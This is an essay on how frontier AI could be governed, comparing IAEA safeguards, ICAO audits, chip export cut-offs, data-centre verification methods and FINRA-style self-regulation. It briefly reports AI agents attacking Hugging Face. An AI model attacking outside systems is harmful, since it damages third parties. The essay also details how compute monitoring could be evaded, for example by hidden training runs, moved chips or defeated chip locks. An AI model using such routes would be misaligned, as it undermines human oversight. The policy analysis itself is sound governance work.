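The IAEA's 1956 statute gives the agency two jobs: to spread the benefits of atomic energy, and to ensure as far as it can that its help doesn't serve a military purpose. Its inspectors get their right of entry from a separate safeguards agreement between the agency and each state, not from the statute alone. States that join the NPT without nuclear weapons must accept a comprehensive agreement, which covers all their nuclear material, but the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises do not have to.

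Each state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they can count, weigh and sample, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. They are looking for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the material could go almost straight into a weapon, the agency aims to detect a loss within about a month.

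Inspectors report discrepancies to the director general, who passes the report to a Board of Governors of 35 member states. Only the Board can find a state in non-compliance, and it can do so without evidence of a bomb. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that the Board may act when the agency cannot verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material, and that the usual standard of proof is the balance of probabilities. After a finding, the Board must call on the state to remedy the problem and report it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, and it can also withdraw the agency's technical help. Harsher measures are up to the Security Council and individual governments, as Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*.

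Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, found that none of the actual cases had followed the formal procedure. No document defines non-compliance, and since 2003 the agency's staff have not felt bound to use the word, which leaves the judgement to the Board. Findlay approves because this lets the staff stay neutral, but it also means that governments with allies and enemies vote on whether a state has broken the rules.

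### What the inspectors found and missed

Carlson counts six states that the Board reported for non-compliance between 1991 and 2011: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

Iraq passed its inspections throughout the 1980s. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checked the material Iraq had declared at the Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked towards a bomb in other buildings on the same site. The agency learned the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere and destroy what they found. With those powers, they dismantled the programme, and in early 2003 they reported no sign that Iraq had revived it. The United States and its allies still invaded, and they found no revived programme either.

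The agency responded to its failure in Iraq with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplement to the safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it must also declare related activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for centrifuges, and must let inspectors visit more places at short notice and take samples. Without the protocol, the agency can usually conclude only that declared material is still in peaceful use, but with it the agency can sometimes also conclude that no undeclared material exists. By the IAEA's count, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force in 2024 and 137 of them also had the protocol, but the agency could draw that second conclusion for only 75.

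North Korea is the best example of inspectors catching a false declaration themselves. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The agency's laboratories analysed samples from the plant and found signs that it had separated plutonium several times. North Korea refused to let inspectors see two sites that probably held the waste, and the Board reported the country to the Security Council in April 1993. The Council only called on North Korea to cooperate. The United States then negotiated a freeze on the plutonium plants, which lasted until 2002, but the inspectors never established how much plutonium the country had already made.

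In Syria, the agency failed to detect a reactor. Israel bombed the building in September 2007, and the agency did not learn that it had probably been a reactor until the following April, when it received American intelligence. Syria allowed one visit, during which inspectors found particles of processed uranium, and then refused to let them return. In 2011, nearly four years after the bombing, the Board found that Syria had violated its safeguards agreement, but the Security Council took no action.

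Iran's case has lasted more than twenty years. An exiled opposition group revealed the country's secret enrichment plant in 2002, and the Board took more than two years to reach a formal finding, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012). The Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006. These helped bring about the 2015 deal, in which Iran accepted limits and much closer inspection, until the United States left in 2018. In this period the system worked roughly as its designers had hoped, because the permanent members of the Council agreed.

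In June 2025 the IAEA's Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions (Reuters, carried by MyJoyOnline). Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined in. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since, and in February 2026 it told the agency that the attacks had made normal safeguards "legally untenable" (IAEA, 2026). The Board did not vote to refer Iran to the Security Council until September 2026. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) describes the move as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto sanctions. In the following quarter inspectors visited only one site in Iran, the undamaged power station at Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

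Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. This contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities, and the agency can't say where any of it is. The attacks, which followed a finding, ended the inspections that had tracked the material. Other states may also have concluded that what they declare to inspectors can be used as a list of targets, and a register of AI data centres would carry the same risk.

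In Iraq, Syria and Iran, the decisive information came from outside the IAEA, through a war, a foreign intelligence service and a group of exiles. An AI agency would need a way to receive such tips and check them independently. It would also need the right to visit undeclared sites from the start, which the IAEA added only forty years later.

### How AI differs from uranium

Nuclear accounting works because removing material from a store leaves less of it there. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer's records still balance. Deleting a copy doesn't prove that there are no others. An agency therefore can't track models the way the IAEA tracks plutonium, and can only monitor the machines that train and run them.

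AI also has no equivalent of the 25-kilogram threshold for uranium. Training compute is the closest measure, but the amount needed for a given ability falls every year, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a simple bomb hardly changes. And two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in what they can do.

Private companies train most frontier models, whereas governments built the first nuclear plants. To judge a training run, an inspector would have to learn secrets that the company's competitors and the inspector's own government would want. Belfield recalls that the American drug industry lobbied against an inspection protocol for biological weapons in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets.

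*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) raises what is probably the most serious problem, that an AI agency would have to start by policing the United States and China. The IAEA has never had to police the strongest states in its field, because under the NPT its inspections verify the claims only of states without nuclear weapons.

Belfield thinks critics overstate the importance of AI being intangible. The finished model is software, but training it takes enormous quantities of chips and electricity, so an agency could monitor training much as the IAEA monitors uranium enrichment. The supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Each item on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. This is a good answer for large training runs, but it doesn't help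 with what happens afterwards, because even constant monitoring of a run wouldn't show who has a copy of the finished model.

### Certifying states instead of firms

ICAO avoids most of the trouble over secrets because it deals with governments. Its 193 member states agree on minimum standards for things like pilots' licences, aircraft and airports. Under Article 38 of its founding convention, a state that departs from a standard must notify ICAO, so that other states can find out. ICAO's auditors examine each national aviation authority, checking whether the country has the necessary laws and enough qualified inspectors, and whether the authority fixes the problems it finds. ICAO publishes how far each state complies and can warn of a "significant safety concern".

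ICAO can't ground an aircraft, but countries with large markets can enforce its standards by restricting foreign airlines, without a vote in the Security Council. If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides that another country's oversight falls short of those standards, it can keep that country's airlines out of the United States. China and the European Union have related rules. After ICAO issued a warning about Thailand's aviation authority in 2015, Japan and South Korea restricted new flights by Thai airlines, and the FAA lowered Thailand's rating. Thailand reorganised its regulator, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017, although the FAA didn't restore the rating until 2025.

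Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) credits Article 38's notification requirement, rather than sanctions, with the near-universal adoption of ICAO's standards. Publicity probably helped, but states also knew that their airlines could lose routes. Notification also gives states a lawful way to opt out. Under an AI version, a host state could opt out of one of the most important rules by notifying the agency that it doesn't require tests of models that developers use only internally.

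Auditing the regulator can also miss a failure at a single firm. The FAA had one of the most respected oversight systems in the world when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A country's AI regulator might similarly have good laws and enough staff but trust the national champion too much.

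Trager and colleagues apply the ICAO model to AI. Their International AI Organization would certify that a state has adopted the agreed standards and can enforce them. They suggest that each state license the development and use of models above a compute threshold, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. National regulators would carry out the inspections, so most secrets would stay within the country. Small states without their own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor firms for them.

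Two trade rules would enforce the certificates. Certified states would refuse to import AI-dependent products from uncertified states, or to export chips and other AI inputs to them. In the stronger version, a state must write both rules into its own law to be certified. The trade bans would then apply automatically, and a government would have to change its law to avoid imposing them. Without such laws, punishing a violator usually takes a political decision that each government would rather leave to the others. Trager and colleagues admit that the stronger version is harder to launch, and that a key state's departure could set off a series of others.

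### Cutting off the chips

Belfield's proposal moves the certification model closer to that of the IAEA. An International AI Agency would check firms and facilities as well as national rules, and might eventually send its own inspectors to data centres. It would develop in five phases. Government institutes would first test models and then share their methods. Governments would then agree on common safeguards at AI summits. Next, the agency would compare what companies do with what they have promised, and finally it would try out inspections.

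If the agency decided that a state did not meet the safeguards, the parties to the Secure Chips Agreement would penalize that state by halting exports of large quantities of advanced AI chips to it until it complied. Belfield expects this to require active participation from only a few places, since the important suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

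The state would keep the chips it already had, so the penalty would work slowly. Belfield expects the largest training runs to grow 10,000-fold between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 2030. Over seven years that is

10,000^(1/7) ≈ 3.7 times a year.

A state whose chips could handle the largest run on the day of the cut-off would have about 27 percent of the computing power needed for the largest run a year later, and 7 percent after two years. Its companies would soon fall behind, so the cut-off would punish the state commercially, but it would not make them less able to build something dangerous. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, then after two years the same chips could do what would have taken nine times as many at the start.

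The threat of a chip cut-off would work best on a rich country that imports all its chips. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as states that might resent it. It would work much less well on China. Belfield wrote in 2024 that a Chinese supply chain independent of foreign technology was years if not decades away, but Huawei already sells AI chips made in China, and in 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's. A state that makes its own chips would lose only the difference in quality and quantity between those and imported ones. That difference will shrink as its industry improves, and the threat of a cut-off is a strong reason to improve it. Belfield accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling and home production, but replies that today's export controls already do. Those controls also offer China no way to earn its access back,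 which the agreement would.

The United States would be safe from the penalty for a different reason. American companies design most of the chips, and the other suppliers rely on American technology and military support. It's hard to imagine them cutting off the United States because an agency had withdrawn its certificate. So the two states that matter most could both ignore the threat.

The import rule proposed by Trager and colleagues is more likely to work on a state that makes its own chips, because that state still wants customers abroad. But its broad form, a ban on goods made with uncertified AI, would now be nearly unusable, because so many companies use AI that the ban could stop most trade with the country. A narrower rule could bar the sale of AI services from uncertified states and keep their models out of public contracts. This would affect American developers, who earn a lot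 abroad. The rule would do little about open models, which anyone can download for free.

### What inspectors could check at a data centre

The agency would need to know how data centres in its member states were being used. Some methods for finding out are much closer to ready than others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on technology that does not yet exist "at governance grade", including on-chip meters, cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules, and verification that does not expose private information.

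| Method | What it can show | Readiness in 2026 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with spot checks | Who holds which chips | Possible with existing technology | Chips from makers outside the scheme, and what any chip is computing |
| Timing a chip's replies | That a chip is within a certain distance | Early products | Who is using the chip remotely |
| Measuring power use | How large and how busy a site is | Mature | The purpose of the work, and small clusters |
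| Repeating parts of a recorded training run | Whether the records of a declared run are true | Research stage | Runs that nobody recorded |
| Meters or locks built into chips | How much a chip computes, or whether it has permission to run | Not ready for use in regulation | Older chips, and chips whose owner has defeated the lock |

Belfield would begin the register with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each chip would have a unique number, and the last registered holder would answer for it if it disappeared. Inspectors would not have to check every chip. Suppose 1,000 are missing from a site that should have 100,000. The chance that a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one missing chip is about

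1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ,

which reaches 95 percent when *n* is about 300. If only 16 were missing, enough for the smallest cluster that Scher and colleagues want to monitor, the sample would have to include about 17,000. Spot checks would catch somebody who was secretly assembling a large cluster, but probably not somebody who took a few chips at a time. The calculation also assumes that the owner can't move chips from one site to another ahead of the inspectors, so the agency would need seals or simultaneous visits.

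The timing method could find chips that have left their registered location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip with a 10-millisecond round trip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software of this kind. A customer in another country could still rent the chip over the internet without moving it.

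Power use puts an upper limit on what a site can have done. With its share of servers and cooling, an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so a site that draws 140 megawatts could be running about 100,000 of them. At the 16-bit precision common in training, each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the whole site could do at most

10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ = 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations,

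which is more than the largest training run known by 2025. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so inspectors would need to know the type as well. Sixteen H100s use only about 22 kilowatts, and no satellite would pick them out.

Inspectors would then ask the developer to account for that total. If its training records covered 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the developer might say that the rest went to answering customers' questions. A hidden training run could fit in the difference. The IAEA also finds small gaps in nuclear accounts, because plants can't measure their material perfectly, but here the gap could be more than half the total. Checking customers' actual use is therefore as important as checking the training.

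In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to test the training records. During training, chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights, and the developer would keep the data, the code and saved copies of the model from different stages. An inspector could repeat one stretch of the run and see whether the result matched the stored fingerprint. Repeating a small part takes far less computing than the whole run, but somebody has to handle the weights and data, which raises the secrecy problem again. Belfield describes a less intrusive check, in which an auditor sends a calculation to randomly chosen chips and learns only whether they answer in time. A chip that doesn't may be busy with an undeclared training run.

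Chips could also carry a lock that stops them from running unless they regularly receive permission, which Belfield suggests as a way to disable smuggled chips. This would be by far the strongest tool, and therefore the hardest to get governments to accept. Anyone who held or stole the keys could shut down another country's hospitals and banks along with its training runs.

For now, an agency could run a register, read power meters and visit sites. With these methods it could notice a large undeclared data centre in a country that let inspectors in, but it could not certify what a declared data centre had trained. Belfield would limit visits to the largest clusters, where inspectors would open randomly chosen racks to check whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

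### An agency without licensing powers

Some advocates would leave inspection for later. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026), who both served on the UN's advisory body on AI, propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would not license models. The agency would maintain a shared body of evidence and support common standards for testing, incident reporting and monitoring. It would also help governments build up their own regulators and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. The network of government AI institutes already does some of this, and the agency could take over the network and open it to poorer countries.

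Chesterman and Hall think the agency could start sooner because it doesn't need everyone's consent. They would begin with a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and companies. The states they have in mind include Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states. The United States and China would be indispensable in the long run, but neither could delay the start. The coalition wouldn't have to wait for a treaty either. Trager and colleagues note that the International Organization for Standardization and the body that manages internet domain names both began without one.

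The history of the IAEA supports starting modestly. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, and it opened in 1957 with both superpowers as members. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Belfield points out that the model agreement for comprehensive inspections was reached about thirteen years after the agency's founding. An AI agency that insisted on full inspection rights from the start might spend that long negotiating them.

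The drawback is that the agency would depend on what others chose to give it. If OpenAI refused to hand over its logs after an incident, the agency, like the UN's scientific panel, could not compel it to. Its members could make cooperation with the agency a condition of selling AI in their markets. Völkerrechtsblog argues that expert bodies can recommend but not compel, and wants a treaty-based organisation whose powers grow through later protocols. The two plans are compatible if the lighter agency comes first and a treaty later gives it the right to inspect.

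That second step may take a very long time. ICAO opened in 1947 but began mandatory audits of its member states only in 1999. By then the United States had been assessing foreign regulators for seven years and restricting airlines from countries that failed. A lighter AI agency might get its inspectors in the same way, if a market as large as the European Union began to judge other countries' AI regulators and those countries preferred to answer to an international body.

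## Setting up a self-regulatory body of developers

Developers could set up their own oversight body without waiting for governments to agree. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation, but most of its power comes from federal law, and the developers have no such law to rely on.

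### How FINRA polices brokers

FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is in practice the only one available. A firm that dislikes FINRA's rules must therefore accept them or leave the business.

FINRA drafts the rules, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's markets regulator, decides whether the important ones take effect. The SEC publishes a proposed rule for comment and can take up to 240 days to approve or reject it. It can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

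FINRA examiners visit the riskiest firms every year and the others at least every four years or so. They can demand documents and testimony, and anyone who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. If a firm contests a charge, a hearing officer and, usually, two people from the industry hear the case. This panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm, which can appeal to a higher FINRA council, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

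Expulsion may shut a firm out of the securities business altogether (Cato Institute, 2026), so courts watch it closely. When the broker Alpine Securities sued, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel the firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the merits. The Cato Institute sees a dilemma, because tighter government control brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

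FINRA's record is mixed. Fortune (2026) cites critics including Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement who thinks the fines are too low, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, who accuses FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it. In 2021 it ordered its largest penalty up to that point, against the trading app Robinhood. The fine was $57 million, about 3 percent of the company's revenue that year. FINRA has also missed frauds. Between 2003 and 2005 at least five sources gave its predecessor credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford, whose $7 billion scheme did not collapse until 2009.

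### What the developers' plan leaves out

The three companies hoped to open their body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, recognise auditors, and spell out how each laboratory should carry out its earlier voluntary promises. The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself.

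The companies had preferred government oversight. 李 reports that the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the idea stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

This plan doesn't require developers to join. Members could sign a contract that lets examiners in and commits them to pay fines, and a court would probably enforce it. But a member that expected a bad result from an examination could resign, whereas a broker that leaves its self-regulatory body has to close. Even if no government makes membership a condition of doing business, customers could make resignation costly by buying only from members, and insurers could do so by charging non-members more.

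SAFA would also have no supervisor. An article in Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, says a supervisor for an AI self-regulatory body would approve the body's rules or send them back, confirm its board, hear appeals, set the threshold for membership, and examine and punish the body itself. A plan by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, reportedly gives this job to the SEC, which has long experience with self-regulatory bodies but can't evaluate a model for cyber or biological threats. A new independent agency would be a cleaner choice, but Congress might take years to create it.

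A small membership creates a problem that no contract can fix. FINRA has thousands of members and could continue without any one of them. In a body of three or six developers, every finding would concern a direct rival of the other members, and one resignation could end the body. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, suggests a partial remedy in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. Government laboratories, public-interest groups, and banks and health-care companies that use frontier models would join as a separate category of member. They would advise on standards and could complain publicly or to a government overseer if the developers ignored them.

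### Who could stop a release

The American proposals of 2026 differ most over whether anyone could stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), which proposes a federal law rather than self-regulation, would give no one that power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing institute, would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Large developers would also hire an independent auditor each year, and the federal law would replace state laws on the same risks.

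Khan (2026) critiques OpenAI's blueprint clause by clause in a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology that borrows its title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan argues that an evaluator who can't withhold permission isn't really a gate, and that the deadline weakens evaluation most when CAISI is busiest. Khan would give CAISI a limited extension instead. Publicity and the threat of a lawsuit may be enough discipline for most harms, but a lawsuit does not undo a catastrophe.

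Khan's other main worry is that Congress could cancel state laws in a day, while the tests meant to replace them would take years to develop, leaving people without the protection of either in the meantime. CAISI would also develop its methods together with the companies it measures, so even a neutral statute could end up relying on the industry's benchmarks. This objection is stronger for SAFA, where the companies would write the standards themselves.

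Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic proposed nearly the opposite. In Khan's summary, a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed something between the two. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release to an American-led body, which would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but later no model could be deployed in the United States without going through the process, a requirement SAFA lacks.

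In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept the FINRA form but have concerns about the details. FINRA has never examined anything that was itself a national security asset. A body with early access to every laboratory's models would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, so they want rules for handling classified findings in place before there are any. They would also have the body certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring, because a certificate based on a model's state on a single day is soon out of date.

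Nguyen and colleagues' boldest suggestion is to split the work among separate institutions. One would define "safe" and "tested" without any industry money. Developers would fund shared testing tools, but research and public-interest organisations would run the evaluations. Each developer would promise funding and access to its models, including internal ones, in a single agreement lasting several years, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either one. The split is a good defence against capture, but several new institutions would compete for the same few experts, and Nguyen and colleagues call talent the scarcest resource.

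In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, wants to keep federal officials out of standard-setting. After a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, the president can dismiss the head of any federal agency except the Federal Reserve, so an AI regulator, or an industry body like FINRA that answered to a federal agency, would ultimately serve the White House. Gadinis prefers an independent board like the one that writes international accounting standards.

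That board began in London in 1973 as a committee of the accounting profession, which ran it for a quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 it separated from the profession, and its members became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and took salaries from a foundation. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has had a veto only over appointments. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

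This is the most useful American precedent for an international overseer, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Gadinis draws. The club reformed because a government regulator forced it to, and companies follow the standards because national laws and stock exchanges require them. The reforms also did not make the board immune to pressure. In October 2008, with banks failing, the European Union pushed it to relax a rule on how banks value their assets. The board did so within days, without its usual consultation.

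### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The White House settled for less than any of these plans. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Google and Meta would stay out of the Paris Declaration six weeks later, while Microsoft did the reverse. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that each company should have:

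1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone else and sees that the company acts on them.

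The accord contains no penalty and names no public body to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, examines the wording in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, so a company that doesn't adopt them breaks no promise. They use "will" only for meeting regularly and establishing standards.

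The fourth layer depends on directors who will stand up to management. OpenAI's own history is discouraging on that point. Its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, reinstated him within five days, and lost most of its members in the process.

The accord had no dates at first. A White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chair of the SEC, formally began work on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. On 3 December the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the six companies. By 31 December each will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.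 By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. According to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Other laws may still give the accord some force. California fines large developers up to $1 million for each failure to follow their published safety frameworks, so a company that writes the four layers into its framework would break state law by ignoring them. OpenAI's blueprint would replace that law with a federal one. Federal prosecutors also have new guidance for judging AI companies' compliance programmes, which emphasises control of agents and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for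 Super Intelligence* (2026). However, prosecutors usually consider compliance programmes only after they have started to investigate a crime.

Supporters treat the accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg said it wasn't "the only thing we will ever do". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the framework a positive step in many ways, although it leaves questions open. Some go further and see advantages in self-regulation itself. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* argues that a body funded by its members can buy testing equipment and update its benchmarks without waiting for Congress to appropriate funds. *Governing AI Without Agencies* adds that industry rules are more attractive because Congress is slow and recent court decisions have weakened federal agencies.

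Critics mostly object to relying on self-regulation alone. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts a narrow role for it under public oversight, and the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) calls for binding enforcement or federal supervision to back the accord. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the harm.

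### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Other dangerous industries have tried self-regulation both with and without an enforcer. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded by adopting a program called Responsible Care in 1988. Members had to follow codes on pollution, accidents and transport, and reported on their own progress. In the program's first decade, the association apparently expelled no members for ignoring the codes.

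Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants, owned by some 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Federal law required these plants to report their toxic emissions, so the researchers did not have to rely on what the association published. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, estimated the normal emissions for a plant of each size and sector, and measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

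When they joined, members polluted more than comparable firms. They then cut their emissions no faster than firms outside the programme, and in some tests more slowly. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. The programme seems to have attracted firms that wanted a better reputation without forcing them to earn it. Since firms chose whether to join, the comparison can't fully separate the effect of membership from the effect of which firms joined.

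Two 2013 studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, using data up to 2001, found that plants in the programme emitted about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than similar plants outside it but had roughly two-thirds fewer accidents. Companies have more reason to prevent explosions, which cost them money and make headlines, than to cut steady emissions, which mostly harm the neighbours. An AI body without sanctions might likewise reduce incidents that embarrass developers but do little about dangers that outsiders can't see, such as a poorly controlled model that a developer uses only internally.

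### The nuclear operators' peer reviews

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every US operator of a commercial reactor is a member. About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes experts from other utilities to observe each plant. The team's report is confidential, but INPO grades the plant, and the utilities' chief executives learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting.

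Most observers judge INPO a success. In 1980 American reactors produced about 56 percent of the electricity they could have produced at full power, and since the early 2000s they have produced about 90 percent. Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. Not all of this improvement is due to INPO, because government rules became stricter in the same years and better operators bought many of the plants.

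The political scientist Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that nuclear utilities put up with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because they believed another accident anywhere would ruin all of them. Federal law also makes each operator help pay for an accident at any other operator's reactor, with a share that is now more than $150 million per reactor. The utilities' joint insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

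Peer pressure alone was sometimes too weak. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut it down because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a damning letter about its management, and the two top executives left.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Developers under the Joint Commitment |
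|---|---|---|---|
| Can a firm operate outside? | Yes, and most did | Not in practice | Yes |
| What does a bad review cost? | Very little | Higher premiums and embarrassment before other chief executives | A critical report to the company's own board |
| Who can shut the firm's operations down? | Nobody, for breaking the codes | The NRC | Nobody, under the accord |
| Do members compete for customers? | Yes | Hardly at all in INPO's early decades, when most were local monopolies | Fiercely |

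The nuclear utilities in INPO cooperated because an accident at one could harm them all, and frontier developers are in a partly similar position. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, politicians demanded controls on the whole industry. But if one AI company shuts down, a rival can take over its customers the same week, whereas a utility gained nothing when a neighbouring plant closed. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would give developers a financial stake in one another's safety. With their own money at risk, the members would enforce standards and review one another's incidents. The insurer could cover moderate losses, such as those from hacked databases, but six companies could not cover the losses from a pandemic.

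### Competition law

A self-regulatory body exists so that rivals can act together, which competition law tries to prevent. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the SpaceX business that includes xAI), alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Similar speeches are weak evidence of an agreement, so the suit may well fail. A standards body's written rule on delaying releases would be much stronger evidence.

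American courts don't accept safety as an excuse for ending competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding among engineers. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers can probably share information about threats and agree on how to test a model. Federal agencies said in 2014 that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if it was properly designed. A joint promise to train more slowly is legally far riskier because it limits what the companies produce.

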